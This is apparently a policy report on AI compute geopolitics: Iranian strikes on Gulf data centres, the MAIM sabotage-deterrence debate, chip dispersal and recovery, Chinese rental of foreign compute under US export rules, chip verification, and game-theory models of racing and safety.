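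*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes on Amazon's data centres and said it had attacked the company for supporting the American military. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, say the strikes disrupted banks and payment platforms that relied on the sites. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets, including Microsoft, Google and Meta.

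AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that back one another up if one has a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed because two of the three UAE zones were lost at the same time. Customers were responsible for any backups further away.

| | United Arab Emirates | Bahrain |
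|---|---|---|
| Early March | Two of three zones out | One zone impaired |
| April | Region unable to support customers | Second zone disrupted, whole region offline |
| 15 September | Data held only in one zone lost for good, work continuing on the other two | All data held only in the region lost for good |
| Next update from AWS | "In the coming months" | Early 2027 |

At the end of April, AWS stopped billing customers in both regions and expected repairs to take several months, Tanna reported for Reuters. The company admitted the permanent losses six months after the first strikes. But *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most customers had already moved, often by restoring backups in other regions.

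Backup plans of this kind assume that failures are largely unrelated. If two zones each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, independently of each other, both will fail in only one month out of 10,000. In a war, the failures are not independent, because the same enemy can attack both zones in the same week. The UAE's zones were far enough apart to survive an ordinary accident, but they were all within reach of Iranian drones. Copies on another continent gave customers protection that copies elsewhere in the Gulf did not.

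These sites provided general cloud services, so the strikes are better evidence of how attacks affect data storage and running software than of how they affect frontier training. A developer that regularly copied a partly trained model to another country could keep the weights after an attack, but it would still lose the chips.

The UAE had planned a single AI campus of ten square miles near Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power, one of the largest projects outside the United States. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the government was revising the plan because of the war (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new design as a network of smaller, hardened sites. An attacker would have to hit more places, but in a country as small as the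 UAE the sites would still be close together and, in a war, exposed to the same enemy.

### The proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage

Iran attacked data centres to punish companies linked to its enemy. A government might have a stronger reason to attack if it thought a rival was about to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such an attack already limits what states can do, and calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a supplier to AI developers and the Pentagon.

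Hendrycks and colleagues start from the position of the country that is behind. If its rival builds superintelligence, the rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. The country behind therefore has a reason to interfere before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues also think it is much easier to disrupt an AI project than to defend one, so a government that understands this will expect its bid for dominance to fail and will not attempt it.

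They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures that starts with spying, followed by secret sabotage and then open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres are near the top, and threats against targets unrelated to AI are at the top. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because the lower steps should be enough.

The name refers to mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, which kept both countries vulnerable and so discouraged either from striking first. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend similar understandings for AI. States would build their largest data centres far from cities to limit casualties, leave them unfortified, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside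 to prevent false alarms.

In their view, fortification would be difficult anyway. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the total cost could rise to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be a serious engineering problem, and the owner could not easily add chips later. A rival could also interfere during the years of construction.

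They say much less about spreading the chips out, although a large network of sites could weaken the threat of attack as much as a bunker would. A defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggested that states which value the balance might agree to keep their compute centralised even when the technology no longer requires it. That would be a lot to ask, because each government would have to leave its most valuable machines exposed on the understanding that its rival was doing the same.

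### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, was among the first papers to examine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and its analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney built on this work. MAD allows a country to own nuclear weapons as long as it does not use them, whereas MAIM would punish a country for getting close to having advanced AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr later contrasted his own approach with "threats of preventative war".

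Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and doubt that AI meets any of them reliably. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and its victim can usually see it coming and identify the attacker. AI improves gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. An AI project may be hidden, and a cyberattack on it may be hard to trace. A government could rely on nuclear retaliation to do enormous damage, but nobody knows whether sabotage would stop an AI project, because the owner could rebuild or move the training elsewhere.

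The country making the threat would also have to fear the response. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States might then treat the threat as a bluff.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, focuses on when states would sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks has suggested that the trigger be thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he expects to take months and to be visible from outside. Abecassis replies that a state that waits until then has almost no margin for error. Developers cannot predict how good their own next model will be at finding software flaws, so a foreign spy agency is unlikely to do better. States could demand inspections, but the proposal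 relies on the threat of sabotage to secure them, and that threat is not credible until a state can tell when to carry it out.

Abecassis also distinguishes denial, which makes a project fail, from punishment, which makes the consequences of success outweigh its benefits. Sabotaging an AI project is an attempt at denial, but he thinks it would only delay the project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries but stopped neither, though he admits that the sample is small. If a delay is not enough to deter a government that hopes for world dominance, the attacker has to threaten something other than AI, which raises the risk of war.

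Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no major power would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that the United States could pull far ahead, because China was only months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja's best point is that the same lag could become a very large gap in ability if AI took over AI research. This strengthens the motive for sabotage, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work.

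In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated the probabilities at issue in this dispute. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would act and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are personal judgements, but they show that three fairly plausible steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion.

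### How long physical strikes would delay an AI project

One researcher simulated strikes by the United States and China on each other's AI infrastructure to estimate the delay they would cause. The simulation starts from a forecast of the world's AI compute and assumes that China's share falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the date of the attack, as the United States stops it from smuggling chips and renting compute abroad. It uses Epoch AI's data on how each country's chips are distributed among large and small clusters. Another model estimates how fast algorithms improve, which depends partly on compute.

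The simulation then removes some of the compute and measures how much later the country reaches the effective compute needed for a given level of AI, such as superintelligence. It covers four kinds of attack.

| What the attacker destroys | Effect on the defender |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 percent of installed compute, once | A short delay, because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones |
| The main plants that make and package AI chips | At its peak almost ten times that delay, but much less once the defender has most of the chips it needs |
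| Both | A peak similar to that for the plants alone, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Both, followed by 90 percent of new compute every month | The longest delay |

None of these attacks delayed superintelligence by more than three years if launched in the last year before the defender would have built it. Earlier attacks could cause longer delays, and the researcher's rough overall estimate is one to five years. Even a single round of strikes meant hitting several dozen sites in the territory of a nuclear power. An attack would be harder for China, because it would have more sites to hit and its armed forces have less reach. China would also damage the supply of foreign chips that its own developers depend on.

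Strikes are most effective early, when the rival has few chips and depends on future production. But at that stage there is little evidence that its project is dangerous enough to risk a war, and by the time the evidence is strong, most of the chips are already in place.

Governments can also reduce the delay by pooling the compute that survives. The simulation assumes that a government could give 90 percent of it to the country's leading developer, which would stop serving customers and use everything for research. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, and its leading developer has 25 of them and uses 15 for research. An attack destroys 80 units and leaves 20. With 90 percent of those, the developer has 18 units for research, more than before the attack.

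In the simulation, pooling compute almost cancelled the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip plants. An attack on the chip plants alone could even speed up the leading project, if it frightened the government into taking over the country's compute. Hospitals, banks and ordinary companies would then lose much of their AI.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the defender keeps paying for new data centres as if there had been no attack, although private investors and insurers would probably hesitate to replace buildings that an enemy had just destroyed. The second is that algorithms keep improving quickly with less compute for experiments. If either assumption is too optimistic, strikes would cause a longer delay. The simulation also leaves out attacks on researchers, the wider economy and most of the power grid.

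Even a delay of a year or two would matter. In mid-2026 China was about six months behind the United States, so a year's interruption would put the United States behind if Chinese developers continued undisturbed. But the United States could strike back, so Chinese development would probably be interrupted too.

### How fast new chips replace lost ones

A simple calculation shows why chip production counts for more than the number of chips that survive. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year. If today's stock is 1, then after t years the country plans to have added 3^t − 1. Let L be the share of today's stock that an attack destroys, and s the share of planned new chips that still arrive. The stock is back to its old size when s(3^t − 1) = L, which gives

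t = ln(1 + L/s) / ln 3.

If the attack destroys 90 percent of the chips and leaves the supply of new ones intact, L is 0.9 and s is 1. The country regains its old stock in 0.58 years, or seven months, without ordering extra chips. At the slower growth rate of 2.5-fold a year that Bogaart and colleagues report for the world, it would need a little over eight months.

Seven months after the attack, the country has as many chips as it had before, but without the attack it would have had 1.9 times as many. The shortfall matters less as the stock grows. One year after the attack, the country has 2.1 times the original number instead of three times, which puts it about four months behind its plan. After two years it has 8.1 times instead of nine, and is little more than a month behind.

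Now suppose that dispersal had saved half the chips instead of a tenth.

| Chips that survive | All new chips arrive | Half arrive | One in ten arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 months | 11 months | 25 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |

Spreading out data centres shortens the recovery by about three to six months. Losing nine-tenths of the chip supply lengthens it by more than 15 months, however well the data centres are spread. The calculation favours the defender because it assumes that buildings with electricity are ready for the new chips. A government that spent heavily on dispersing its data centres while depending on a few chip plants would be protecting the data centres, which are easier to replace than the chip supply.

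The table understates the value of dispersal in the first weeks after an attack. A country that still has half its chips can keep its most important services running while it waits for more, but one with only a tenth left may have to choose between its army, its hospitals and its AI developers.

### What stays concentrated

Companies have mostly been concentrating their computing power in very large sites. Vogt and Kollars list an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana and a proposed campus in Utah with its own gas pipeline and power station. Two-thirds of planned American data centres are in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Such sites are far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues would like, but they concentrate a great deal of value in a few places. Vogt and Kollars think large countries have some protection because most of their sites are at home, where only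 a very aggressive enemy would strike.

Splitting one campus into ten gives less protection if all ten sites draw on the same grid or pipeline, because one attack on it could disable them all. Each site needs its own power and fibre connections, as well as guards. A company that can get cheap electricity at one large site has little reason to pay for this, since the country as a whole would get most of the benefit in a war. Governments that want more dispersal would probably have to pay for it or require it.

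Chip production is even more concentrated than data centres are, so an enemy could cut off most of the supply of new chips by attacking a few plants, many of them in Taiwan, without attacking any data centres.

Physical distance also offers little protection against hackers. If all the sites run the same software, one flaw may let an attacker into all of them. Each site that helps to train a model holds a full copy of its weights, so adding sites gives spies more places to steal them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to prefer such methods to missiles. If they are right, dispersal protects best against missiles, the least likely kind of attack.

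### Whether harder targets make war less likely

Spreading out and hardening data centres could make a conflict less likely by leaving an attacker with little to gain. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient. This would offer the kind of reassurance that the superpowers got from submarines and other well-protected weapons, which ensured that their deterrents would survive a first strike. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM also includes resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances. A government confident that it could survive an attack, or a rival's temporary lead, would feel less pressure to race or to strike first.

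Under MAIM the same measures are dangerous, because they let a country pursue dominance without fear of sabotage. Delaney argues that people who want sabotage to restrain the leader should prefer remote, visible data centres without the very highest level of security, while those who want the United States to stay ahead should prefer hardened sites and more research on distributed training. Delaney adds that moving to hardened sites would take the leader time and money, which might give China a chance to catch up.

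Dispersal also makes a rival's AI projects harder to watch. A training run on one giant campus is visible from space as a building with a huge power supply, but one divided among 20 sites could look like ordinary cloud computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that poor information could lead a government to miss a real bid for dominance, or to mistake ordinary work for one and attack without reason.

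The argument for resilience is stronger if the strike simulation is roughly right. A threat that can delay superintelligence by only a few years cannot deter two determined governments for decades, as the threat of nuclear war has. The danger may be greatest when one country has begun to scatter and harden its data centres but has not finished. A rival that sees superintelligence as a threat would then know that waiting would make an attack less effective.

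## How data centres abroad shift pressure between states

Companies put data centres in other countries to find cheap electricity, reach customers or get around a government's restrictions. This gives more governments a way to interfere with the work, and spreading out the sites weakens some of those governments much more than others.

### Who has a hold on a data centre

Suppose a Singaporean company owns a data centre in Malaysia, fills it with American chips and rents them to a developer in Beijing. Malaysia can tax the site, inspect it, seize the machines or cut off the electricity. Singapore can order the owner to turn a customer away. The United States can refuse to license the next shipment of chips or attach conditions to the licence. The developer can take its work and money elsewhere if it has kept copies of that work and can find spare chips.

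Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state that hosts data centres can more easily impose its rules on AI than a state that has none. It could, for example, require a legal check whenever a developer brings its data and algorithms to a site. A state can also write laws for data centres abroad, but these are hard to enforce and other states may contest them.

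| Party | Main powers | Effect of spreading sites over several countries |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Tax, inspect, seize, cut off power | Weaker, because each host controls only part of the compute |
| Owner's government | Order the company to refuse customers, hand over data or close a site | About the same, though host laws may conflict with its orders |
| Chip supplier's government | License or refuse new chips and parts | About the same if all sites use that country's chips |
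| User | Move its work and money | Stronger, if other sites have spare chips |

Suppose each host country has a 2 percent chance of seizing a site in any year, independently of the others. A company with all its chips in one country has a 2 percent chance of losing them all. With sites in ten countries, it has an 18 percent chance of losing at least one, but if it did, it would usually lose only a tenth of its chips. Spreading chips out therefore protects well against seizure, though it makes a model easier to steal.

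The chip supplier's government has less control over chips already installed abroad than over new ones. But a host state that seized a data centre and lost its supplier would be left with chips that were quickly losing value.

### Where the world's AI chips are

Lehdonvirta and colleagues were the first to try to map the AI chips that anyone can rent from a large cloud company. In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent and listed every cloud region (a cluster of connected data centres near a city). For each region they recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent. They also interviewed ten experts from government, research and the cloud companies.

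Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 public cloud regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately, and customers could rent AI chips in 101 of them. They divide the world into a Compute North, whose chips are suited to training models, a Compute South, whose older chips are better suited to running them, and a Compute Desert, which has no AI chips in the public cloud. The table puts the line between North and South at Nvidia's A100 from 2020.

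| Group | Best chip on offer in October 2023 | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 17 | United States, China, Japan, UK, India |
| Compute South | V100, from 2017 | 13 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | UAE, Qatar, Norway |

The United States had eight of the nine regions with the H100, then Nvidia's newest chip, and the Netherlands had the other.

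A count of regions with AI chips is a poor guide to computing power. China had 27 such regions and the United States had 22, yet the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. The cloud companies keep their chip numbers secret, and none of the experts could or would supply them. The count also leaves out Google's own chips and all private clusters.

In 2023 Malaysia had one cloud region with AI chips, all of them old. By early 2025 SemiAnalysis (2025) was tracking about three gigawatts of data centres under construction there, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. The UAE had three cloud regions in 2023, none of which had AI chips for rent. It is now building an AI campus near Abu Dhabi, and the Middle East Institute puts the combined plans of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at eight to ten gigawatts.

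Malaysia and the UAE have both received much newer chips than the V100, so on hardware alone they would now belong in the Compute North. But American companies are to operate the Abu Dhabi campus, and Chinese developers have rented many of the chips in Malaysia. Hosting chips gives a country some power over the people who use them without giving it an AI industry of its own.

### American compute in the Gulf

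On 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus near Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the official reasons. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, so American cloud companies could serve them with little delay. The UAE could supply nuclear, solar and gas power. It would also invest in data centres in the United States, and the region would come to rely on American technology. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus, American companies would help operate it, and only large American cloud companies and other approved providers could use its chips.

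Critics worried that the chips would end up in China. David Sacks, then at the White House, replied that AI hardware was too bulky to smuggle in a briefcase like diamonds, according to The National (2025). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, objected that the deal could undermine AI development in America.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the first paper in a longer project, warns that spies or employees could steal a model's weights or sabotage the machines. It also warns that the host's courts and intelligence services, even in a close ally, could force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Moving a data centre is slow and expensive, so a host could use American dependence on its sites as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Brookings compares this dependence with the world's reliance on Taiwan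 for chips, though it does not expect data centres to become as concentrated. Google, which builds data centres around the world, funds the project through its charitable arm, Google.org.

A host state's leverage depends on what the data centre does. Companies have a reason to run models close to their users but can train them almost anywhere. If the UAE closed a site in Abu Dhabi that only ran a company's US-trained models, the company would lose customers in the region and might lose a copy of the weights, but it could still build its next model. If the company trained its best models at the site, closing it could delay the next one.

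The campus is still far too small to give the UAE much leverage of this kind. In 2025 sources told Reuters that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, the Arab Times reported. In November 2025 Washington approved 35,000 for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. By July 2026 only a first batch had reached G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that builders had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the planned capacity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that engineers were only starting to bring them into service.

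The war with Iran has also made the Gulf less attractive to investors. Just Security calculates that a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs and a modest insurance premium would make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States. Stan writes that Reuters could not establish whether the UAE had approved the plan to split up the campus. A split would not change the UAE's power over the operators, because all the sites would still be on its territory.

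So far the United States has influenced the UAE more than the UAE has influenced the United States. In 2023 the UAE cut its AI ties with China after scrutiny from Washington, according to a think-tank report cited by DW. But in July 2026 the United States gave up much of its control over chip sales. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Emirati government, G42 and eight American companies can receive advanced chips without a licence.

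Just Security argues that Washington gave up a valuable source of influence and got little in return. The licences that these buyers no longer need had set security conditions on earlier shipments, including limits on Chinese use of the data centres. Just Security also notes that President Trump's family has financial ties to G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency company, though this does not show why the government changed the rule.

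The American government kept some control. G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless the government extends it, and G42 will have to apply for a new one if it has not become an American company by then. The exemption does not override American restrictions on what buyers may use the chips for, and in November the government added one aimed at Chinese customers.

### How Chinese developers rented the chips they could not buy

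In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025). The engineers planned to train a model at a Malaysian data centre, where their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, and then take the model home.

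Chinese companies also use advanced chips through data centres abroad. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Many Chinese customers signed contracts for five to seven years.

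American export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad because the controls applied to the sale and movement of goods. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Commerce Department decided in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. The department confirmed this in 2014, when few people expected rented chips to matter to national security. A Chinese company still needed a licence to buy the best chips for its own site abroad, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the department's export control agency, reminded sellers in May. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to the Chinese company without any of them entering China.

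Washington had reasons to leave this gap open. Tan points out that American intelligence agencies can learn about Chinese projects from cloud providers, that Chinese customers were paying rent to companies that bought American chips, and that Washington could threaten to end the rentals later. It could use that threat only once, because Chinese companies would then look for other suppliers. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, as it did in 2025.

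### What the rule of 19 November requires

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies worldwide, provided the seller knows how the buyer will use the chips. It covers companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, and their subsidiaries elsewhere (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

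The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 newer chips would exceed it several times over.

The rule counts data centres together if their operators have linked them to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings. A developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators might stay below the limit, but using all the chips for one training run could make the data centres count as linked.

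Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may lose access to future American chips. The government also brought back licence requirements for several groups of countries. It extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of smuggling, but exempted American companies operating there.

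According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with controls on physical shipments. The rule concerns data centres abroad, but Chinese companies can also rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks they mostly avoid this because American agencies could watch them more easily there. The Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House by May 2026, would let the government restrict these rentals too.

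### How much a cut-off would delay Chinese models

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a November report carried by The Business Times, that the company expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One source said that American companies' safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and that the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

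The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete cut-off that has not happened. Some data centres may get licences, and others may keep serving Chinese customers below the limit. Chinese developers can also adapt. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets it match models about three times its size.

A longer interval between releases would lengthen China's lag by less than the interval itself grows. Suppose each new Moonshot model is six months behind the frontier at release, and the frontier advances steadily. With a release every six months, the company's newest model is between six and 12 months behind, or nine on average. With a release once a year, it is between six and 18 months behind, or 12 on average. Doubling the interval thus adds three months to the average lag. The increase would be larger if Moonshot also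 had to train a weaker model, and smaller for China as a whole if other developers released models in between.

Renting computing power abroad let Chinese developers use chips that they had been unable to import since 2022. Using sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan protected them against trouble with any one host country, but nearly all the chips came from American companies, so a single American rule could affect every site at once, much as Iranian drones could reach all of Amazon's data centres in the UAE. To escape this pressure, Chinese developers would need chips from a supplier that the US government cannot control, and Huawei does not yet make enough even for China.

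The host countries have little power to resist. A Malaysian data centre that ignored the rule would risk losing its supply of American chips. Malaysia's government had already been helping to enforce American controls. Its trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). Host countries may lose less than they feared, because data centres in Asia have begun to look for American customers to replace the Chinese ones.

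Tan warns that strict rules could still push these countries towards Chinese technology in the long run. Each data centre would have to check who its customers really are, which costs money, and an operator might prefer a supplier that did not require these checks. The risk is small while Chinese chips are scarce, but it will grow if Huawei produces many more.

### How states could count and inspect scattered chips

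If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI, each would want to check that the other was complying. A few giant sites at home would be the easiest to check. If a developer instead rented chips in five countries, inspectors would need permission from all five governments. They would also have to add up the developer's use across companies that treat such figures as secret. Tan notes that a developer can split a training run between clusters, rent through shell companies and hide its internet address.

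A register of chips would help with the counting. Manufacturers would record the serial number of every advanced chip, and owners would report each sale or move. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If an owner had secretly moved 5 percent of its registered chips, a check of 60 would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one missing, whether the owner had 10,000 chips or a million. A register would not reveal unregistered chips, including those sold before it began.

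A location check could show whether a chip is still in the right part of the world without an inspector's visit. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a code that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that answer shows the chip is not in mainland China, whose border is about 2,000 kilometres away. An owner could delay the answer, but this would only make the chip look further away than it is. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require such checks on exported AI chips.

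Location checks would help against smuggling, which is easier than Sacks suggested. Brookings notes that single H100 and H200 chips are small enough to smuggle. But a location check could not have detected the rentals in Malaysia, because those chips were where their owners said they were. To find out who was using them and for what, inspectors would need the operators' customer records and some record of how many chips each job used and for how long. Tan suggests that operators start with customers whose use exceeds a certain threshold, since only very large jobs could train a frontier model.

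The best place to count chips is the factory, because a handful of plants make nearly all the advanced ones. Inspectors who knew how many chips left TSMC and SMIC each year could compare the total with the register and look for any chips missing from it. This would require China to open SMIC's records to outsiders, and Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise, to open TSMC's.

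## What formal models say about racing and safety

Counting and inspecting each other's chips would be worthwhile for the United States and China only if racing makes AI more dangerous. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out when it would. Their models show which conditions would tempt governments and companies to cut corners on safety, but can't show how they actually behave.

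### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of this work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
| μ | Highest possible capability; the larger it is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners |
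| s | A team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1 |
| Δ | Gap in capability between the best team and the second best |

Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its capability c minus its safety level s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level then matters. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, so the rival's success is as good as its own when e = 0 and as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

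Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The follower is less capable by Δ, so it can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e.

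The leader can choose a safety level of up to s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more, and still win, so it has no reason to choose less. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

At maximum enmity (e = 1), a gap of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. A gap of 0.5 lowers it to 50 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 percent with a gap of 0.2 and zero with a gap of 0.5.

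The gap, Δ, is the leader's head start divided by the time a developer would save by dropping all its precautions. With a six-month lead, the gap would be 0.5 if dropping them saved 12 months. If it saved only three, the gap would be 2, and the leader could take every precaution however hostile the two sides were. This supports Anthropic's argument that a comfortable lead lets developers be more cautious. But the relevant gap is between the top two teams. If the teams are companies rather than countries, a longer Chinese lag would do little for safety, because Anthropic's closest rivals are American.

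### More teams and more information

The average gap between the two most capable teams is μ/(n + 1), so extra teams usually make for a closer race. If everyone knows everyone's capability and μ is no larger than e, the overall chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if teams know less. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

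| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because no team can then tell whether it is weak enough, or the race close enough, to make cutting corners worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the follower is close.

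In some cases, sharing information or adding teams lowers the risk instead of raising it. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when all capabilities are public. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and capabilities are private, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. A newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and others supports the usual result. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the model shows that dividing an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

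### What luck changes

In the basic model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m = 1 and 88 percent if m = 10. Cutting corners therefore gains little while research is still a gamble, and much more once the remaining steps are clear. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e, as in the simpler model.

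Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. In one simulation, public knowledge is safer until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

The three researchers illustrate the effect of m with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The example is imperfect because calculations had by then shown that this was improbable.

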